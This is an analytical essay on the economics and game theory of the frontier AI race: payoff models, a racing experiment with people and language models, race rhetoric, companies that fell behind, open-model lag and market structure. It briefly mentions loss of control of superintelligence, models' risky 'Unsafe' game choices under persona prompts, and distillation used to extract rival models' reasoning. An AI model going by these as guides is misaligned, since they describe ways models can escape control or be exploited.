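Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, set out the argument about payoffs in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. She starts with an ordinary arms race between two players, who each own goods worth 10 and can spend 1 to build weapons. A player who builds alone takes everything the other owns, so each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then replaces the weapons with an AI that is certain to destroy everything both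 players own. Neither player has a reason to build this AI, even if the other is already building it. Finally, she supposes that the AI has a 50% chance of destroying everything, and that otherwise the arms race goes on as before. The table gives the payoffs for player A.

| | Arms race | Certain destruction | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | 9 | −11 | −1 |
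| Only B builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the last column, A should do whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and −1 by building. If B builds, A gets −10 by holding back and −6 by building. This is an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, mainly because the payoff for racing alone, called T in the two-company game, falls from 9 to −1. With Grace's numbers, T turns negative once the chance of destruction passes 45%.

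That threshold is high because Grace treated destruction as no worse than being robbed. A more general version also lets the size of the disaster vary. Suppose that winning safely is worth W to a company, a catastrophe is worth −D, and mutual restraint is worth 0. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, racing alone is worth (1 − *p*)W − *p*D, which is negative when *p* is more than W/(W + D). The threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The formula leaves out the harm of losing to a rival because it covers the case in which no rival is racing.

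Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both lead companies in the race, have given probabilities in this range, each putting the chance of disaster at 10% or more. Grace reported in Time that nearly half of the more than 550 AI researchers she surveyed in 2022 saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares AI developers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. She argues that many people building AI quickly doesn't show that doing so is in their interest, because they may be mistaken.

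*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to states. Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted America to race because he expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the same assumption makes a race extremely dangerous. A country that saw its rival about to gain such an advantage would have a strong reason to attack first, and a government rushing to build superintelligence would be more likely to lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman also expect a race to undermine liberal democracy.

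### What to do when rivals won't stop

Racing may not be a dominant strategy, but it doesn't follow that a company should stop while its rivals continue. In the game with a 50% chance of destruction, A still does better to build if B builds. An executive who accepted the whole argument could keep racing while asking everyone to slow down together, which is roughly what Amodei did in September 2026.

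Stopping alone makes sense only under further conditions. Grace mentioned several in Time, including how much danger each extra racer adds and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. Suppose that each builder separately brings a 50% chance of destruction, so that two bring 75%, and that the loser of the race gives up only 4 of its 10. If B builds, A now gets −8.5 by building and −7 by holding back, so A should hold back even if B never does. Neither change alone is enough to make holding back the better choice. A sixth racer also adds less danger than the second did, because much of the danger already exists.

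A company that drops out of the race can still make its rivals' AI safer. Grace built a model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one example, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. One side puts all its effort into speed. If the other works only on safety, it is sure to lose the race, but half of its safety work helps the winner. In the model, working only on safety is still the second side's best choice.

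A simplified calculation shows why. If both sides race, the chance of avoiding both dangers is 86%. If one side works on safety instead and halves the dangers, the chance rises to 93%. That gain outweighs a 5% chance that the rival uses its victory badly. But racing would be better if less than about a sixth of the safety work reached the rival. The model also assumes that a company cares about the future of the world, and it leaves out the company's lost sales.

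The most serious difficulty is that companies disagree about the danger. A company that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, does better by racing whatever the others do. One such company is enough to keep the rest racing, unless they have reason to stop even when others don't. If Anthropic stopped, a rival that thought Anthropic's fears were exaggerated wouldn't change its mind, and it would have one fewer competitor.

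People can also agree about the danger but weigh it differently. Grace admits that a delay might not matter to later generations but could mean death for people whom AI would otherwise have cured. A founder who weighs those deaths heavily would count mutual restraint as a loss, and would slow down only if the chance of catastrophe were much higher.

### An experiment with people and language models

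*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race when the danger changes. About 340 people played in pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 more points in that round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

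The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level. But a winner could lose everything they had earned, including the prize. The chance of this grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player who finished behind faced no such risk. The table shows a player's expected points if both players stuck to one choice throughout.

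| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At 10%, always choosing Unsafe earns more than always choosing Safe, whatever the other player does. At 60% and 90%, it earns more only if the other player also always chooses Unsafe, as in Grace's assurance game. The real game was more complicated because players could mix their choices. A single Unsafe move against someone who always chose Safe would win the whole prize at little risk.

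In *Humans Are More Diverse*, a reanalysis of the data by Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), people chose Unsafe, the racing option, only 56% of the time in the first five rounds. But the size of the danger mattered less than the payoffs suggest it should. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the danger was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was the other player's last move. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had done so.

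The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed. The effect of race position was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it slightly reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe. The pattern could also come from the game's rules rather than from fear. Only a winner can lose its earnings, so a player who expects to finish behind can collect the extra points for Unsafe at no risk.

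Pham and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, and Google's Gemini models between 73% and 83%. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, roughly in line with the table. But changing the instructions to describe an executive as very daring instead of very cautious raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. When they tested a small model's understanding, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The models' choices are therefore poor evidence about what anyone would do in a real race.

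The human results provide little direct evidence about companies, which deal with investors, suppliers and governments and can talk to one another. The danger in the game also fell only on the winner, while Grace's argument depends on a danger that everyone shares. Still, people facing the same rules and risk behaved very differently, with some choosing Unsafe almost every time and others almost never, so the payoffs left them a real choice. Their tendency to follow the opponent also suggests that a company's beliefs about its rivals could matter a great deal.

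### How talk could start a race

In an assurance game, someone can start a race just by persuading the players that it has already begun. In the two-company game with T equal to 2, a company slows if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to slow, so a company that puts the chance at 60% will slow. If repeated warnings about the rival lower that estimate to 40%, the company will race. The rival will then have good reason to race too, and the warnings will come true even if they were false at first.

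*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) raised this concern early. The paper, by two Cambridge researchers, examined the language of a race separately from the race itself. It listed dangers including cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. It accepted that the language partly described real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2019) went further, arguing that a country had more to fear from the perception of a race than from falling behind, because the perception would lead everyone to rush out unsafe systems. Its argument didn't depend on superintelligence, and it dismissed fears of a robot uprising.

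In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh made the stronger claim that the story of a race between America and China to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). In a longer passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he calls the story a fiction in important respects, because a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. But in the same passage he describes a real race to human-level AI among companies based mostly in the United States. His argument therefore disputes the claim that China forces the companies to race, but does not address the claim that they force one another to.

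Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gives some of the evidence. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread the technology through the economy and doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence. The government hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, which it probably would do if it were seriously trying to build superintelligence first. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways of developing general AI.

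This is better evidence about the Chinese government than about Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build human-level AI, as Transformer acknowledges. American companies began racing without a government plan, and Chinese ones could do the same. Governments also don't always publish their most important military plans.

Transformer also reports a small example of how American rhetoric can affect debate in China. The Trump administration published its plan for global dominance in AI in July 2025, a few days before an AI conference opened in Shanghai. At a meeting there, one Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

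But talk of a race didn't produce the spending on its own. According to Transformer, American fears of an AI race with China date from 2017, while the hyperscalers' current surge in capital expenditure began only in 2024, after ChatGPT's success. The talk probably did more to hinder agreement on a common limit on speed than to drive spending.

### The missile gap and other precedents

People who think America is imagining its race with China often point to the missile gap. In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the government on nuclear war, wrote that key experts thought they were "again in a desperate race" (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). In 1961 new intelligence, including satellite photographs, showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of such missiles, fewer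 than the United States. The Bulletin calls this a "mistaken sprint", though it adds that not every sprint for a new weapon has been a mistake.

Ellsberg's "again" refers to the earlier race against Nazi Germany for the atomic bomb. That race was also partly imaginary, because Germany had given up a serious attempt to build a bomb by 1942. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 when he learned this, but almost everyone else stayed. Likewise, the United States built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles after it knew that the missile gap was false, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than America. Both races continued after the original reason for them had gone, so correcting a false belief about China might not be enough to stop the AI race.

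The missile gap is also a poor match because American officials were wrong about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, which it kept secret. Anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, so a mistake about China's published models would probably not last long. Mistakes about what China intends or is building in secret are easier to make. The comparison fits the American companies even less well, because they use each other's products and hire each other's staff.

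Grace instead uses history to show that people often hold back from valuable technologies. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. Many countries have avoided human cloning and editing the genes of babies without a treaty binding them all, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. In the United States, regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A for about 30 years, although the bacterium kills some 500,000 people a year worldwide.

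These cases count against the idea that people always build whatever is profitable. But regulators, not companies, imposed the strep A ban. Asilomar is a closer parallel because the researchers chose to stop, but there were few of them, they worked mostly with public money, and the genetic engineering industry hardly existed. Grace concluded that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think, but she wrote that when OpenAI had only just found a mass market. Anthropic alone has since taken in more than $33 billion in nine months.

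### Who profits from the argument

Critics accuse the companies of exaggerating the race to avoid regulation. Transformer gives several examples besides OpenAI's and Meta's well-known appeals to Washington. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a California bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year the American Edge Project, a campaign group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China while its head criticised state AI laws. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) blames this rhetoric for a "deregulation sacrifice", and quotes a Republican and a Democratic senator who both spoke of the need to beat China at a hearing in May 2025.

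The opposite accusation is that the leading companies exaggerate the danger to protect their lead. David Sacks made it in September 2026, when he told them to "stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic". China's state-run Global Times quoted him with approval. In its article *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), the Beijing analyst Zhang Xiaorong calls the proposed slowdown a way for front-runners to turn short leads into "lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian, of Fudan University, adds that large companies can absorb the cost of audits and safety tests, while smaller ones would struggle.

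Liu is right about any rule with a fixed cost. A $100 million safety audit would cost Anthropic about 0.15% of its annual revenue at its third-quarter pace, but it would cost a company with $1 billion in sales 10%. A limit on speed, however, would protect the leaders' position only if it also slowed their followers, who would otherwise catch up. That is why the Global Times pays so much attention to Amodei's wish to bring China under similar limits.

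Zhang also suggested that Anthropic wanted an excuse for slower growth before it sold shares to the public, but its revenue rose 47% that quarter, so it didn't need one. The Global Times is right, though, that Anthropic kept ordering enormous amounts of computing power while its chief executive called for restraint. A company might do that because it wanted everyone to slow down but didn't want to slow down alone, or because it didn't mean what it said about restraint.

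The accusers have interests too. The Chinese government wants America to lift its controls on advanced chips, which Amodei wants to tighten. Transformer reports that Sacks has invested in Meta and xAI, which compete with Anthropic. It also discloses that its own main funder, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, has close links to Anthropic.

A company's interest in making a claim is a good reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. In 2017, Sam Altman sought billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI, warning American intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official concluded that this was only a sales pitch, Transformer reports, citing the New Yorker. OpenAI also asked for favours when it warned about China in March 2025, but by 2026 the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu had models close to the American frontier. OpenAI stood to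 gain both times, so knowing its motive wouldn't have helped anyone decide which warning to believe.

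## What happens to companies that fall behind or leave the frontier

No large company whose main business is outside AI has yet failed because it fell behind in AI. Companies that depend on their models have done worse. Four of them gave up or cut back frontier training in 2024 and early 2025, and three of those lost their founders to large technology companies in the process. These cases are the most direct test of the claim that a company must race to survive, but there are only a few of them.

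### Large companies with another main business

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple have each lacked a leading model of their own at some point since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Company | What it missed | Revenue | Share price | Staff and independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Had no good answer to ChatGPT in early 2023 | Search revenue grew 8% in 2023 and 13% in 2024 | Alphabet lost about $100 billion of value in one day in February 2023 | Merged its two AI laboratories, still independent |
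| Meta | Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025 | Grew 22% in 2025, as in 2024 | Fell 11% in one day in October 2025, after a forecast of higher spending and a large tax charge | Replaced much of its AI leadership, still independent |
| Microsoft | Relied on OpenAI's models | Grew 15% in fiscal 2025 | Fell 10% in one day in January 2026, partly over its dependence on OpenAI | Hired most of Inflection's staff, still independent |
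| Apple | Delayed its new Siri in March 2025 | Grew 12% in the September quarter of 2026 | Trailed the American market in 2025 | Lost its AI chief, relies on Google for models |

Google fell behind in language models even though its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's models. It kept training models, and people continued to use its search engine. In March 2025, two years after the release of GPT-4, Google recovered the lead when its Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests of AI models into one score. Google had its own chips and enormous profits, which most companies that fall behind don't have.

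Meta took about 18 months to go from Llama 4 to the model that Mark Zuckerberg called its first frontier model. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, whose founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to run its new AI team. An intermediate model, Muse Spark, scored 154.6 on the index in April 2026, according to Epoch AI, about level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Meta's advertising business kept growing just as fast while its models were poor, and investors seemed more worried about its spending than about its place in the race.

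Microsoft chose to depend on a partner, OpenAI. When Microsoft tested a large language model trained entirely in-house in August 2025, the model came only 13th in a public ranking based on users' votes. Microsoft could still sell OpenAI's models, and it added Anthropic's to its office software that autumn. Investors took fright in January 2026 when they learned that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's contracted future cloud revenue. The danger to Microsoft therefore came as much from OpenAI's finances as from its own position in AI.

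### Apple's cheaper route

Apple is the most useful case because it never really joined the spending race. Its capital expenditure was 12.72 billion dollars in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's AI spending trails far behind other megacaps. It's not hurting sales* (2025). Amazon spent about ten times as much in 2025. Apple then cut this spending by 36% in a year, as Mediafax's *De ce Apple refuză să investească miliarde în inteligența artificială* reports, while its quarterly research budget rose from 8.5 to 11.4 billion dollars.

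Apple pays for access to other companies' work rather than for data centres. It developed its current models with Google, and the most capable one runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, according to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026). The price is secret, but Hindustan Times' *How 2.5 billion devices will win Apple the AI race* (2026) gives a reported figure of 1 billion dollars a year, while Observer mentions an analyst's estimate of 5 billion for the agreement. Apple had 136.1 billion dollars of free cash flow in fiscal 2026, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple’s capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026). That is more than twice the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta over about the same period.

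Being late did Apple some harm. Its shares had risen only 8% by the end of October 2025, against 16% for the S&P 500 index of large American companies, according to Associated Press' *Apple* (2025), although tariffs had also hurt the company. The head of its team for large models left for Meta that summer. Yu and colleagues scored companies' use of AI from their annual reports, and since 2023 they have given the top mark to all of the "Magnificent Seven" technology giants except Apple. But Apple's revenue grew faster in 2026 than in 2025. Sales in the September quarter rose 12% to 114.5 billion dollars, after rising 8% in the same quarter a year earlier.

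Thoelcke (2026), in *Apple Has Gotten 'Zero Out of AI.'*, calls this Apple's best fiscal year ever, with no revenue from AI, and asks how long that can last. Some of the analysts Mediafax cites fear that Apple will go the way of Nokia, the phone maker that the iPhone ruined. Nokia's revenue was about 51 billion euros in both 2007, when the iPhone came out, and 2008, but by 2013 it had agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft. Apple's sales in 2026 therefore can't show that it is safe. A closer parallel to Nokia's failure would be a new device that people used instead of a phone, and Apple could lose to such a device even if it had the best AI model in the world. OpenAI is working on devices with Apple's former design chief, Jony Ive.

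### Companies that live by their models

The smaller companies had nothing else to rely on. The table shows what happened to four that gave up or cut back frontier training, and to Mistral, which continued it with far less money than the leaders.

| Company | Value before | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | $4 billion (June 2023) | Gave up its consumer chatbot strategy in March 2024 | Microsoft hired two founders and most of about 70 staff, for a reported $650 million in fees |
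| Adept | About $1 billion (March 2023) | Stopped building its own general models in June 2024 | Amazon hired its chief executive and much of the team, for a reported $330 million licence |
| Character.AI | $1 billion (March 2023) | Stopped training large models from scratch in August 2024 | Google hired both founders and about 30 of 130 staff, for a reported $2.7 billion |
| 01.AI | Over $1 billion (November 2023) | Stopped training the largest models around the start of 2025 | Part of its training team moved to Alibaba, and it began selling services built on DeepSeek's models |
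| Mistral | €5.8 billion (June 2024) | Continued at a smaller scale | Investors valued it at €11.7 billion in September 2025 |

None of the four went bankrupt when it cut back. Character.AI kept about 20 million monthly users, who didn't need a frontier model to chat with invented characters. By mid-2025 it was earning at a rate of more than 30 million dollars a year while running on open models that other companies had trained. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, reported revenue of more than 100 million yuan (about 14 million dollars) for 2024. Both businesses are far smaller than what their founders set out to build.

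Independence was harder to keep. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all survived as legal entities, but in each case a large technology company hired the people it wanted and paid to license the technology. Investors did fairly well. Inflection's reportedly got back somewhat more than they had put in, and Google's payment valued Character.AI at about two and a half times its last valuation. Giving up could be tolerable or even lucrative for founders and investors. The main losers were the company as an independent organisation and any staff who had hoped it would become the next OpenAI.

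Mistral shows that a company can survive behind the frontier for some years. Its annualised revenue passed $400 million in early 2026, up from about $20 million a year before. It sells to European companies and governments that want an alternative to American suppliers. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder. A second or third company like Mistral would find fewer such customers, so others may not be able to repeat its success.

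Staying in the race doesn't guarantee independence either, since xAI never dropped out and is now part of SpaceX. By Epoch AI's estimates, which it marks as speculative, xAI used more than seven times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, and Grok 4 still scored lower. In April 2026, xAI's newest model was about nine points behind the leader, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

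### Were the companies that stopped already weak?

Inflection and Adept had little revenue and left the frontier because they couldn't see how to pay for the next model, so their later troubles don't show that leaving ruined them. Adept said that continuing would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money. The head of Character.AI said that training frontier models had become too expensive even for a very large start-up. When a company stops because it is running out of money, the shortage causes at least some of its later troubles, and the company might have fared worse if it had spent its last few hundred million dollars on one more model.

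The technology giants survived a period of weak models because they were rich, and their wealth also let them catch up, so their survival may not show that falling behind is safe for other companies. Yu and colleagues find that technology companies that use AI more tend to have a higher market value relative to the book value of their assets, but they don't claim that AI caused the difference. Investors may value a company highly for other reasons, and the high valuation may then make it easier for the company to pay for AI.

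No strong model company has left the frontier by choice, so there has been no fair test of what would happen to one that did. The closest case is OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, when its revenue stalled for two months. Most of its existing customers stayed, but two months is much too short to tell what a year without a competitive model would do.

OpenAI or Anthropic might well be in serious trouble after such a year, because both committed to fixed payments in the expectation of rapid growth. They took on those commitments partly because they were racing. Character.AI was able to shrink because it hadn't promised anyone hundreds of billions of dollars.

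### How long a lead lasts

Leads have been short, so missing one model is less likely to be fatal to a company than it would be if leads lasted for years. GPT-4 held the top of the capabilities index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 leading models. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, for OpenAI's o1.

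This count makes the race look more open than it was, because it includes times when a company replaced its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 took over, so OpenAI held the lead for at least 194 days in a row. By Epoch AI's published scores, OpenAI also led from 10 June 2025 until the data ended a year later, except for 23 days in November and December 2025 when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. Globaia, a website that charts the same index, counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the record passed from one company to another, or one every three or four months over about three and a half years.

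Many of the differences on the index, however, are too small to mean much, and a company could rank second for a year without its customers noticing. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

Sales in 2026 suggest that this is roughly what happened. OpenAI led the index for nearly all of the year to June, but Anthropic overtook it in quarterly revenue. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes this to Anthropic's work on making Claude the standard tool for programmers while OpenAI and Google competed for the best scores in mathematics and science. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon beat it on the tests used in the analysis, but users found Claude more reliable. A company that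 falls behind on general tests can evidently still grow very fast if it is ahead in something people pay for.

A short lead could also bring a lasting advantage. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model a company that builds a product on someone else's AI model. As its staff use the model, they learn where it fails and how to instruct it, and much of that knowledge is useless with a rival's model. When this learning is strong, the model's developer does best to charge a low fee at first, so that the customer uses the model heavily and later finds it hard to leave. If the customer can use its experience with another model, the developer will find it harder to keep the customer.

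Anthropic's customers may be loyal in this way even though the company earns most of its revenue from very recent models, because customers who move from one Claude model to the next keep most of what they have learned. Measuring loyalty would require knowing how many customers leave Claude altogether.

### How closely open models follow

When the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones is small, a company can more easily leave the frontier and survive by building on free models, but a frontier company can charge a premium only for a short time.

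Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for open models has changed little. It was three months in October 2025, and a later analysis put the average since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the gap looks larger in points than in months. Chinese developers make most of the strongest open models, and Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models in general have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

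The newest figures cover particular skills and show longer lags. Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, puts open models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026. They were about seven months behind in a September test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

Developers can also train for well-known tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate. If that correction applied to the four-month estimate, the true lag would be nearly eight months.

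Cloutier and colleagues use a different measure and get a more dramatic result. They divide the history of language models into three periods and find that the time open models took to match the first important closed model of each period has halved from one period to the next. A version of DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model after 8.5 months. In the current period of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

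Three periods are weak evidence of a trend, and a model can match the first model of a period while still trailing the frontier. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151 on Epoch AI's index, but GPT-5.4 Pro already had 158. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although a newer Kimi model scores higher on their tests. Interconnects AI, a newsletter that follows open models, describes them as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

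### When following pays

A follower saves money by letting others find out what works. Suppose that a frontier model costs 10 billion dollars to develop, and a company can match it for 1 billion if it waits four months. Following is then the better choice unless being first earns at least 9 billion more. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about 23 billion dollars in four months. If it kept 40% of that, or about 9.2 billion, after the cost of serving customers, and would lose all of it by being late, leading would be barely worthwhile. If half of its customers would wait for the later model, following would be clearly better. Apple earns far less from selling models, so under the same assumptions it would do better to follow.

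The assumed saving may be too large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up. Such a company can copy published ideas and hire people who know the unpublished ones. Within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. But the leaders can copy too, and even a follower that instantly understood a new model would need perhaps three months to train its own.

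The more powerful shortcut is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Researchers can pass on much of R1's reasoning ability with surprisingly little text, about 4 billion tokens, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Fast Company Middle East reports that one user allegedly sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract its way of reasoning. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. In the example, a follower might therefore have to spend 2 or 3 billion dollars instead of 1 billion, which would still be a bargain.

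Companies that follow the leaders depend on them to sell access to their best work. In 2023 Google began holding back research papers until it had turned the results into products, and frontier companies can also reserve a model for selected customers or their own staff. Public information doesn't show how far ahead their unreleased work is. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release.

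Buying a model from a supplier also protects a company only if the model doesn't replace the company's own product. In 2023 Chegg, an American company that sold homework help to students, admitted that ChatGPT was hurting its business, and its shares fell by 48%. Chegg had already announced a product based on GPT-4, but students could go straight to ChatGPT. In October 2025 Chegg cut 45% of its staff. Apple is in a stronger position because people need a device to use any chatbot. Apple can also change supplier as long as several companies sell models of similar quality. If only one supplier were left, Apple would have much less power over the price.

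### Will one company take the whole market?

Economists had reason to expect that. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. A model is expensive to train but cheap to run. If training costs 10 billion dollars and serving every customer in the world costs another 10 billion, one company could do it all for 20 billion, while five companies that each trained their own model would spend 60 billion in total. Vipra and Korinek added that one model can do many jobs and that early entrants get the scarce chips and engineers. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where the inputs are easier to find.

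The prediction about competition behind the frontier has held up well. No company has a monopoly at the frontier in 2026. OpenAI was the clear market leader in mid-2023, but Anthropic has since overtaken it in revenue and Google has returned to the frontier. Prices have also fallen steeply, which one wouldn't expect under a secure monopoly. However, Vipra and Korinek allowed for a few leaders as well as a single one, and they warned that companies might sell below cost to win the market. OpenAI is still making heavy losses, so prices could rise if some competitors gave up.

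One reason for the difference may be that running models has turned out to be expensive. Agents that work for hours use far more computing power than the short chats of 2023. If serving the world cost 100 billion dollars in the example and training still cost 10 billion, five companies would together spend 150 billion, and a monopolist would spend 110 billion. The monopolist's saving would shrink from two-thirds of the five companies' total cost to about a quarter.

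Training costs have also risen, and the economist John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains why they might keep rising. If the cost of entering a market is fixed, a larger market has room for more firms. But in some industries a firm can keep improving its product by spending more on research or advertising. When the market grows, better quality becomes more valuable, so every firm spends more, which raises the cost of staying in the market.

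In one of Sutton's models, each of N equal firms earns S/N² before its fixed costs, where S is what all customers spend. If S is 100 and each firm must spend 6.25 to take part, there is room for four. If S grows to 1,000 and the cost stays at 6.25, there is room for twelve. But suppose that firms choose their quality, and that making a product 1% better raises fixed costs by β%. The number of firms is then given by

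N + 1/N − 2 = β/2

and the size of the market has dropped out. If β is 4.5, there is room for four firms when S is 100 and still only four when S is 1,000. Each of them just spends 62.5 instead of 6.25.

Frontier AI looks much like this. The American frontier companies are the same five as in 2023, although the market is many times larger and the hyperscalers' capital expenditure has grown about fivefold. The contest models discussed earlier also predict heavy spending, but in Sutton's model, demand can also grow without making room for newcomers.

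In the model with four firms, a firm whose quality falls 20% below the others' loses nearly four-fifths of its earnings before fixed costs, and at a third below it sells nothing. That would support the claim that a company must keep up or leave, but in the model a worse product costs as much per unit to make as a better one, whereas smaller AI models are much cheaper to run. A company behind the frontier can therefore undercut the leaders and still cover its running costs. This is probably how Mistral and the developers of open models stay in business, even if none of them earns the profits that Sutton's leading firms compete for.

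### If AI does most of the research

Google and Meta recovered while people did most AI research. Anthropic's plan to have its models build their successors depends on AI taking over most of that work, and some people think a company that is behind when this happens will never catch up.

Suppose two companies are four months apart. The leader's AI triples the speed of its research, while the follower's weaker AI only doubles it. After a year, the leader has made 36 months of progress at the old pace and the follower 24, so the gap has grown from 4 months to 16. The leader's better model then widens the difference in speed, and the gap grows even faster. Epoch AI thinks something like this could happen within a few years, even if the difference in computing power stayed the same, because the leaders can run more copies of better models. Vipra and Korinek similarly argued in 2023 that models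 able to improve themselves could give early leaders a durable advantage, but only if those leaders also made even larger investments in research, production and distribution.

Several things could limit the leader's advantage. Experiments take time and chips however quickly an AI thinks of them, so tripling the supply of ideas may not triple the speed of research. If the leader sells access to its model, the follower can use it to speed up its own work. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing ones, but this rule is hard to enforce. The follower can also keep copying discoveries, which is easier than making them.

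There is no clear sign yet that leaders are pulling away. Open models have trailed by three or four months overall for the past year. They trail by more in particular skills, but the tests that show this have no earlier results, so we can't tell whether those gaps have grown. Still, a steady lag is weak evidence about a change that has barely begun. An executive who expected most research to be automated by 2028 could accept everything in Google's and Meta's histories and still refuse to fall two years behind in 2026.

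The same belief is less reassuring for companies that are already far behind. If the leaders are going to pull away, a company two years behind would have to catch up first, and even Meta found the cost of catching up enormous. A company like Apple could keep its customers and its cash, but it would have to buy its most important component from a supplier that no one else could match.

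## Whether fear of rivals or expected profit explains the spending

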